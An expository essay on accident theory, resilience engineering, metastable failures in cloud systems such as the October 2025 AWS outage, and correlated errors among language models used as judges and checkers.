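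Perrow attributed the accident at Three Mile Island to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that faults can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators can't understand in time. In a tightly coupled system, there is little time to respond before a fault spreads. The plant's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other designs.

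Each property requires a different kind of organization. When faults combine unexpectedly, the people closest to them need the freedom to investigate and improvise, since no manual covers the situation. When parts are tightly coupled, one person's improvisation can upset the rest of the plant within seconds, so everyone needs to follow a central plan. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so central control suits it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its departments can largely run themselves. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both local freedom and central control. Perrow argued that no organization can fully provide both, and concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

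In his view, adding safety devices doesn't solve this problem, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead. The builders of the Fermi reactor in Michigan added a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

A safety device can do harm because it adds possible interactions between parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of parts. Adding ten safety devices raises that to 5,995, so 10% more parts create 21% more pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, though, and a device can prevent more accidents than it causes, so engineers have to find out case by case whether a device does harm.

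### Organizations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including two Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electric utility. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini replied to Perrow for the group in 1991, arguing that these organizations changed their structure as conditions changed. On a carrier, orders normally pass down the ranks. When the pace picks up, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and in an emergency the crew follows a rehearsed plan. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. If this is right, an organization can use central control at some times and local discretion at others.

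Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits of such organizations. Their members look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the work itself, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. *How Civil Institutions Build Resilience* (Langeland, Manheim and colleagues, 2016) points out that these organizations rely heavily on reports of near misses because mistakes are too harmful to learn from by trial and error.

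The evidence comes mainly from interviews and long periods of watching people work. It shows in detail how careful organizations operate, but it can't show that their habits keep them safe, because the researchers chose organizations with good safety records and did not compare them with similar ones that had many accidents. Those organizations may have had the same habits.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raise the more damaging objection that the Berkeley group studied the wrong kind of system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and leaving enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything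 technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's idea of complexity. The good safety records therefore don't contradict his theory, and may even support it. The habits could still be worth copying, but there is little evidence that they would be enough in a system like Three Mile Island.

### A test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to settle the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it seemed to favor the Berkeley group. Its commanders regarded an accidental detonation as intolerable, and they had money, discipline and many layers of backup. Sagan reasoned that if the kind of trouble Perrow predicted appeared even there, that would be strong evidence for his view.

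Using declassified records and interviews, he found a long series of close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so the signal to take off sounded instead. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear missiles, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights.

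In another case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, as a safeguard. If contact with the station was suddenly lost, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station, the loss of contact could have been mistaken for the Soviet attack that the bomber was there to rule out. Sagan also found that the military often hid mistakes or blamed them on individuals, and so learned less from near misses than the Berkeley group's account would suggest.

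La Porte replied in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that his group had described how certain organizations work and had never claimed that their methods could prevent every accident. In his view, Sagan had turned field observations into a rival theory to defeat it. Sagan's evidence can also be read two ways, since no American weapon ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The officer's action at Volk Field can be seen as luck or as the last of several safeguards working as intended. Sagan showed that discipline and money had not removed the danger, but he could not show how close any of these incidents came to disaster.

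### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors argue that both sides confuse the reliability of the parts with the safety of the whole. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. In 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, and the movement produced a brief false signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, and a second computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines.

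Reliable people can cause accidents too, as when the operators at Three Mile Island followed their training and cut back the cooling water. Someone who ignores a dangerous instruction is acting safely, even though failing to follow instructions counts as unreliable.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with the conditions that must always hold, such as keeping the lander's engines running until touchdown. They then ask who or what enforces each condition, and whether that controller has an accurate picture of the situation. The controller may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Engineers also use STAMP to look for hazards in a design before anything goes wrong.

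Dulac and colleagues apply it to Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made more than 2,000 people ill in 2000 and killed seven. The province had stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratory and left the work to private companies, but had not required them to report contamination to the authorities. An investigator who looked only for broken parts might miss this gap, because the pipes and tests could all work without the authorities finding out about contamination.

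They also say that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was more backups. Engineers can often remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design or give operators more time. Perrow (2012) later gave similar advice in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recommending that engineers build systems from separate modules so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the rest. The two sides still disagree about systems that engineers can't easily divide or slow down, such as nuclear reactors, which need cooling even after a shutdown.

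Investigators can describe almost any accident afterward as a failure of control. This makes STAMP useful to them as a checklist, but it is hard to imagine an accident that would prove it wrong.

### How safe practice wears away

Controls that work on the first day may not work ten years later. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why, with a model in which any kind of work has three limits, set by cost, effort and safety. Managers push to save money and workers look for easier methods, so both tend to move the work toward the safety limit. They feel the limits on cost and effort every day but may not notice the safety limit until an accident. Backups make it even harder to notice, because a worker who skips one check sees no harm as long as another safeguard holds.

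One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light showing that they were open. The ship was also low at the bow, because the crew had taken on ballast to reach the loading ramp and the schedule left little time to pump it out. The people who designed the ship, built the harbor and set the timetable had each made choices that seemed reasonable to them, but nobody was responsible for checking the combined effect of those choices.

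The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, which killed seven astronauts. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981. After each flight, engineers studied the damage and decided the remaining safety margin was acceptable. As more flights returned safely, they accepted more damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice.

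Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, while their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. She called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find that they had broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

The shuttle program's 24 safe flights before the loss of *Challenger* were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

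Drift is easier to recognize after an accident than before one. Dulac and colleagues note that the shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for its roughly 4,000 most critical components, each allowing a flight despite an unresolved problem. Deviations were so common that no one could have used them alone to predict which part would fail. Vaughan's account of the decision is very detailed, but one case can't show how often organizations drift the same way without having an accident.

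### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

Saying that an accident will happen eventually is hardly a prediction unless it comes with a rate. In 1984 Perrow did predict that a major nuclear disaster would occur within a decade, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded two years later. But in 2012 he wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone tries hard to be safe, and the managers at those plants had not. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he gave much the same explanation for *Challenger* and for the 1984 chemical leak in Bhopal, India.

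Very few accidents meet so strict a definition. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island doesn't, because better management could have prevented it. Eighteen months before the accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but it did so only after the accident. Perrow had anticipated this kind of criticism. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, he wrote, and only hindsight shows which mattered. Some of the company's experts also feared that the proposed advice would cause a different accident. But the engineer's warning described almost exactly what later happened.

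Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. The Berkeley group treated air traffic control as complex and tightly coupled, while Leveson and her co-authors call it loosely coupled. The ground stop of November 2026 partly supports both views, since each center could keep its own aircraft apart but all the centers relied on one network.

Frederick Wolf tried to measure both properties at American oil refineries in 2001 and found that the more complex refineries had more accidental releases of chemicals, though they probably also had more equipment that could leak. Still, his study shows that researchers can test a more modest version of the theory, in which more complexity and less slack make accidents more likely. The nuclear industry also had enough small accidents for such a test. *Book Review* gives estimates by Perrow that imply 15 to 30 accidents of the kind he had in mind among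 the roughly 3,000 event reports a year in the early 1980s. The stronger claim, that such accidents are inevitable, is still almost impossible to test.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions, because their workings are opaque even to their developers and they can act faster than a person can step in. He also named exceptions. A court that uses AI advice on sentencing works slowly enough for someone to catch a mistake, and hospitals' shared interest in safety may lead them to exchange lessons. He suggested using varied designs and limiting a system's speed outside its intended setting, but called his proposals largely speculative.

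Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, sided with the Berkeley group, arguing that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, doubted that this is realistic when almost anyone can obtain an AI model. They placed the AI of the time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, since few systems passed one model's output to another. They expected it to become tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. AI agents that hand work to each other are a step in that direction.

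Bianchi and colleagues chose these positions by judgment, and their examples don't quite fit the theory. In one, a translation system turned "Good morning" into "Attack them" and an innocent man got into trouble with the police. Perrow would have called this a component failure, because people trusted a single faulty output. Bianchi and colleagues also cite Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's theory, although he did not count it as a confirmation.

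Later work has mostly used Perrow to classify risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on him to separate linear from non-linear risks, but its example is a supply chain. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Leveson's ideas instead, and argues that developers often confuse making a system work better with making it safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that anyone applying Perrow to a particular AI system has to explain which interactions they mean. None of these works measures complexity or coupling in an AI system in use, or shows that systems with more of either fail more often. So far they have shown that AI systems resemble the ones Perrow described, which is a good reason to look for such accidents but not to call them inevitable.

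The idea of drift may be easier to test. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies face the same pressures NASA did. They cite competition, models released without disaster, safety staff whose concerns may not reach decision-makers, and companies that largely check their own work. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", since a company that revises its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience.

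They propose comparing the dates and content of these revisions with safety findings and competitors' actions. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if they are drifting, rules should loosen after competitors act. The policies are public, so researchers could begin now. The two explanations can be hard to separate, though, because a rival's new model often brings competitive pressure and new safety findings in the same week.

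## What keeps an overloaded system from collapsing?

Rasmussen and Vaughan studied how small departures from the plan add up to an accident. Resilience engineering researchers, who also study how people keep systems working, add that people often depart from the plan because it no longer fits the situation, and that doing so often prevents an accident.

Hollnagel (2020) divides resilience into four abilities: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. In a hospital emergency department during flu season, staff respond to a rush of patients by calling in nurses or opening a spare ward. They monitor how many people are waiting and how many beds are free, so they know a rush is coming before the corridors fill up. They learn by reviewing last winter, including the nights that went well. *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience* (Herrera, 2018) also counts studying what went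 well as part of learning. Staff anticipate by asking what they would do if the nearest other hospital closed. A weakness in one ability can undo another. For example, a department with plenty of nurses to call will call them too late if it doesn't monitor the queue.

### Running out of room

David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility assumes only that resources are always finite and that change never stops. It follows that every unit, whether a nurse, a server or a company, can handle only a limited range of situations and will sooner or later meet one outside that range. Graceful extensibility is the ability to extend the range when this happens, rather than collapse as a brittle unit would. No unit can extend its range far enough alone, so each depends on its neighbors for extra capacity. Woods (2019) stresses that organizations have to invest in this ability before they need it.

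The danger grows quickly near the limit, which Woods calls saturation. Suppose one nurse can assess 20 patients an hour, and arrivals and the time each patient needs vary at random. By a standard formula from queueing theory, a patient then spends an average of 1/(20 − a) hours waiting and being assessed, where a is the number of arrivals per hour. At 10 arrivals an hour, the average is 6 minutes, and an eleventh adds 40 seconds. At 18, it is 30 minutes, and a nineteenth adds another 30 minutes.

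Now suppose 24 patients arrive each hour, so the queue grows by four an hour. If a colleague who can assess five more an hour joins, the queue shrinks by only one an hour. Clearing it then takes four hours if the colleague starts after one hour, and twelve if the colleague starts after three.

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three ways adaptive systems break down, with examples from firefighting and crisis management.

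- Falling behind: problems arrive faster than people can deal with them, until nothing is left in reserve. A fire spreads to another floor while the second group of engines is still on its way.
- Working at cross-purposes: each group does something sensible for its own task that hurts the others. A crew outside sprays water through a window and drives the heat toward a crew inside.
- Relying on outdated methods: people keep doing what worked before. Firefighters stay inside because that is how they usually put out fires, although this building is about to come down.

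The theory is easy to recognize in past events, but few studies have tested it. Moerman (2022) calls a study of how railways introduce new trains a first attempt to assess it. Software engineers can measure more, and they have found that a system can keep falling behind even after the original problem is gone.

### Overload that outlives its cause

When a program sends a request to another program and gets no response, it usually tries again. This helps if a message got lost, but if the other program is slow because it is overloaded, the retries add to its load. Suppose an app calls a service, which calls a second service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database doesn't respond, one tap on a phone can send it 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

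The extra requests can keep the database overloaded after the original problem has ended. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from Facebook.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request if they get no answer within four steps. The server can answer 140 requests in that time, so the tipping point is a queue of 140. A surge that leaves a queue of 100 is harmless, because clients get their answers before they would resend, and the server clears the queue in 20 steps with its spare capacity of five requests per step.

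With a queue of 175, a new request waits five steps, and its sender sends a copy before the answer comes. The server now receives 60 requests per step but can answer only 35, so the queue grows. Once the wait passes eight steps, every client sends a second copy. The server also spends a growing share of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. Limiting clients to one retry wouldn't help, because 60 requests per step is already too many. The queue would shrink only if demand fell from 30 new requests per step to 17 or fewer, although the server handled 30 easily before the surge.

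In this simulation, clients resend requests that seem lost and the server answers whatever it receives, which are both sensible behaviors on their own. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures generally arise when parts that would each stabilize alone keep disturbing each other. This explanation also covers failures other than overload, such as one they report at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

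Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Companies publish reports on few of their failures, mostly severe ones, so these figures represent severe outages better than ordinary ones. Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty. He wrote that control engineers and hospital researchers had long known of such problems, and that some of the work's advice on organizations echoed Rasmussen.

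### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, one of its databases became unreachable in northern Virginia, and the trouble lasted until the following afternoon. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) is the fullest source.

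DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which works like an address book for the internet. One AWS program regularly generates a plan of which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate zones so that plans can still be applied if one copy fails.

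That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had put a much newer plan in place. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with the old one. The fast copy was cleaning up outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan, which was now in use. At 11:48 p.m. the database's entry in the address book went blank. The automation couldn't repair it, so engineers had to. They identified the problem within an hour and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

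By then the trouble had reached EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a lease on each of its physical machines and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. For more than two and a half hours, leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers already running kept running, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on machines without a lease.

When the database came back, EC2's management software tried to renew the leases on all the physical machines whose leases had lapsed. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and the software added new attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It was also a metastable failure, because the overload continued after the database outage that triggered it had ended. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work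 and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every physical machine had a lease.

The backlog then spread to the software that sends network settings to new virtual servers, so customers could start servers that had no working connection. This caused a third system, which checks the health of AWS's load balancers (which spread traffic over many servers), to find faults in healthy equipment. It took that equipment out of service, then put it back at the next check. The switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic response that removed still more capacity. This is a clear case of working at cross-purposes, because removing faulty equipment is a good rule, but here it took away working machines when customers needed them. Engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

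New virtual servers worked normally again from 10:36 a.m., and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m. Restoring the database took less than three hours, and the rest of the recovery took almost twelve. AWS's account explains the mechanisms well but gives no queue lengths, so outsiders can't calculate how far past the tipping point the system was.

### Defenses and what they cost

Engineers can stop an overload from making itself worse by refusing some requests so that the system can finish the others. This is called load shedding, and it finally worked for EC2. It hurts the customers whose requests the system refuses, and AWS kept some limits until early afternoon, hours after new servers had begun to work normally. Someone also has to decide which work to drop. For Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, AWS held back background jobs in favor of requests that needed an immediate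 answer.

Clients can help by waiting longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, longer waits removed the failure but slowed responses. Putting first attempts ahead of retries removed it without that delay, because the server could handle 35 requests per step and only 30 were new. In a chain of services, engineers can also let only one layer retry, which cuts the 27 requests to 3. If that is the top layer, each retry repeats all the work below it, including the steps that succeeded.

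Spare capacity can keep an overloaded system from collapsing, but the amount needed may be large. In the simulated case, the server would need room for more than 60 requests per step to clear even a moderate queue of retries, about twice what it needs on a normal day. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, argues that staying out of the vulnerable range is impossible for some systems and expensive for others. The alternative is to predict where that range begins before an outage reveals it. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) does this by combining queueing formulas, simulations and small imitations of a service.

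Isolated compartments limit how far a failure can spread. AWS divides its services into regions for this reason, and most of the damage stayed in northern Virginia. But a defect in Redshift, a data analysis service, made it look up certain user accounts in Virginia regardless of the customer's region, so some customers in every region were locked out for about an hour and a half. AWS's support center moved to another region as planned, but it then turned away legitimate customers because a program that supplied account data returned wrong data. AWS had prepared for that program to stop responding, but not for this. Compartments also need more spare capacity in total than one shared pool, because each must have enough for its own busiest hour.

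Limits on speed give people time to notice a mistake, but they also delay useful changes. With a staged rollout, a company updates only a few machines at a time, so an urgent security fix takes longer to reach everyone. AWS promised to limit how much capacity its health checks can remove at once, which will sometimes leave faulty equipment running longer.

The last reserve is people with time to think. Companies pay engineers to be on call whether or not anything goes wrong, and a manager looking for savings may judge that expense only by the nights when nothing does.

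### Engineers in the middle of an outage

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports the findings of a meeting in New York in March 2017, during a blizzard called Stella, where about 20 people went through three recent incidents in detail. They came from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University, whose researchers had already spent weeks watching engineers at the companies.

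In one incident, an engineer wanted to set up a single test server, but the change began installing a new version of Apache, the software that delivers web pages, on several hundred servers, where it failed to start. The update went out in stages ten minutes apart. This kept the site running while the team looked for the cause, but they were losing servers as they worked and had to judge how many more the site could lose and still run. Some of their monitoring tools also needed Apache and had stopped. The site stayed up largely because the update process was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

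In another incident, a company recorded every command its engineers typed, partly so that it could study incidents afterward. When the system that stored these records slowed down, each command had to wait until the attempt to record it timed out. Even the simplest commands took minutes when the engineers needed them most.

The report concludes that none of the incidents had a single root cause. Each came from several hidden weaknesses that had existed for weeks or months before a minor event combined them. Technical buffers such as queues and backup machines absorbed the first effects and then ran out. People also acted as buffers, sometimes before the technical ones were exhausted. They moved work elsewhere, gave up less important goals and joined in without being asked. Some who weren't needed stayed free in case a second incident began.

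This help also distracts the people fixing the problem, since they are best able to explain the situation to newcomers and tell managers when it will be over. In the incidents they discussed, colleagues mostly had the sense to stay away. Sacrifices are hard to defend afterward, because when an engineer shuts down a service and prevents something worse, critics see only the shutdown.

The companies chose the incidents themselves, and in all three the engineers prevented a full outage, so the study has the same weakness as the Berkeley group's work on aircraft carriers. SNAFUcatchers also assert that most such systems would stop working within weeks without constant attention from engineers, which is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

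### The dispute over "Safety-II"

Critics say resilience is a vague idea and that its supporters rarely measure it. Cooper's *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020) argues that resilience engineering and related approaches rest largely on untested claims. Hollnagel's *RAG* explains that counting accidents doesn't measure resilience, because resilience is something an organization does, and a year without accidents may only mean that nothing difficult happened.

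Hollnagel (2010) proposes rating the four abilities instead. He breaks each into concrete questions, such as which events an organization has prepared a response for and how it chose them, and grades the answers from "excellent" to "missing". Researchers have tried the method on a hospital ward, in *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience*. The ratings can show a team where it is weak, but there is little evidence on the more important question of whether teams with better ratings cope better with the next surprise.

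Nancy Leveson edited the first book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she now sharply criticizes the field. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, which tries to ensure that as few things as possible go wrong, with Safety-II, which tries to ensure that as many things as possible go right. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man, because in 40 years she had met no engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward".

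In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) objects partly to Safety-II's wording, because more things can go right without fewer going wrong. A chemical plant can meet its daily production target while releasing toxic chemicals. She also warns that people who study success become overconfident, as NASA did with each shuttle that came back safely. Her main objection is that Safety-II makes operators responsible for too much of a system's resilience, and they then take the blame when they can't cope. She thinks designers should build resilience into the whole system.

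Hollnagel has never proposed giving up prevention. Leveson notes, with some irritation, that his first book on the subject attacks standard practices for 200 pages and then recommends keeping them. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues distinguish safety through central control from safety through "guided adaptability", in which managers help people on the spot to adjust. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who agrees with parts of both positions, writes in *safe by design* (2020) that the two sides disagree because Leveson regards a system that depends on people adapting as badly designed, while resilience engineers think every design has gaps that someone will have to fill.

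Leveson is right about the vocabulary, because "go right" is too loose to guide an engineer. But the two sides agree more than their language suggests. Leveson also rejects the idea of a root cause, and she wants designs that let people adapt when something unexpected happens.

The AWS outage partly supports both sides. Leveson's method, which involves checking whether each controller has an accurate picture of what it controls, might have exposed a program that checked its plan once and then relied on the result for too long. But nobody had foreseen the collapse of the lease system, so the engineers had to improvise a remedy. AWS has since promised to test that recovery process regularly, which would make part of their improvisation a planned procedure.

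## Do AI systems that share models and suppliers fail together?

Running several copies of a program protects well against the failure of one copy but poorly against a design flaw they all share. AWS ran three copies of the program that updated its network addresses, so that losing one would do no harm. All three had the same flaw, and in October 2025 two of them together erased the address of a working database.

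### Why a third backup may add almost nothing

Nuclear engineers needed to calculate this risk because a reactor's safety depends on backup pumps and generators not failing together. In 1975 Karl Fleming of General Atomic, an American reactor company, proposed the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. In the earlier example of two communication links, a beta factor of 0.1 raises the chance of losing both from one day in 10,000 to about one day in 925.

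With a third link, all would fail together only once in a million days if they were independent. If the shared cause takes out all three, the chance is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

or about once in 1,000, hardly better than with two. To do better, engineers have to reduce the shared part. Many reactors, for example, have a pump driven by steam as well as electric ones.

AI researchers usually measure the correlation between two models' errors instead. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models always fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

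p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation. Two checkers with error rates of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 fail together about once in 917 tries, almost the same as with a beta factor of 0.1.

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows how a common cause works in ordinary software. The update made CrowdStrike's security program try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. The program runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. An automated checker had approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 inputs.

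CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The 8.5 million affected computers were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

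AI companies increasingly use one language model to check another, but a checker that shares the other model's mistaken assumption won't catch the resulting error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. On the first, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

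Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a third test, 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated.

Models can share more wrong answers than random guessing would predict simply because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. The tendency of more accurate models to make more similar mistakes is harder to dismiss. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found this trend, on two sets of hard questions, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. They used a different measure of similarity, which corrects for accuracy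 and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

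### Nine judges, two votes

If judges make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

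9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By the same formula, a panel with this correlation could never be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39), however many judges it had. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The test treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same when AI judges checked product labels for online shops, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, whereas in Kohli's test the best single judge matched or beat the panel. A panel worth only two or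 three votes can therefore still be useful if no single judge stands out.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 leading models all get the same question wrong, in which case no method of choosing among their answers can help. This happened on open-ended problems in mathematics and programming, but almost never on multiple-choice tests. Estimates based on pairs of models put the rate 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. On one set of science questions, shared failures went from almost none to some when the models had to write their own answers. Multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole group of models fails together, because with 67 models and a handful of options, one model will often pick the right letter by luck.

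The results also vary widely with the task. Across 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A company that wants to know whether two models fail together has to test them on its own work, because a figure from another task may be far off.

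### How a better system can leave everyone worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that a shared system may not benefit everyone, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. A human interviewer ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. Hiring software does better, ranking that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Interviewers at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the software gives both firms the same ranking.

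| Method | First firm's chance of hiring the good applicant | Second firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 41.25% | 41.25% |
| Only the first uses software | 47.5% | 38% |
| Both use software | 40% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than when they relied on interviewers. The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If the first firm has hired the wrong person, a second firm with its own interviewer assesses the remaining applicants independently and picks the good one 65% of the time. With the shared software, it takes the next name on a ranking that has already proved wrong, and gets the good applicant only 50% of the time.

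The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the software ranked the good applicant second 25% of the time instead of 20%, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Applicants may also suffer if every firm turns down the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model, the share would be 75%, because every firm would pick the same people. Using different language models cut the share to about 20%, which is still far higher than with independent choices.

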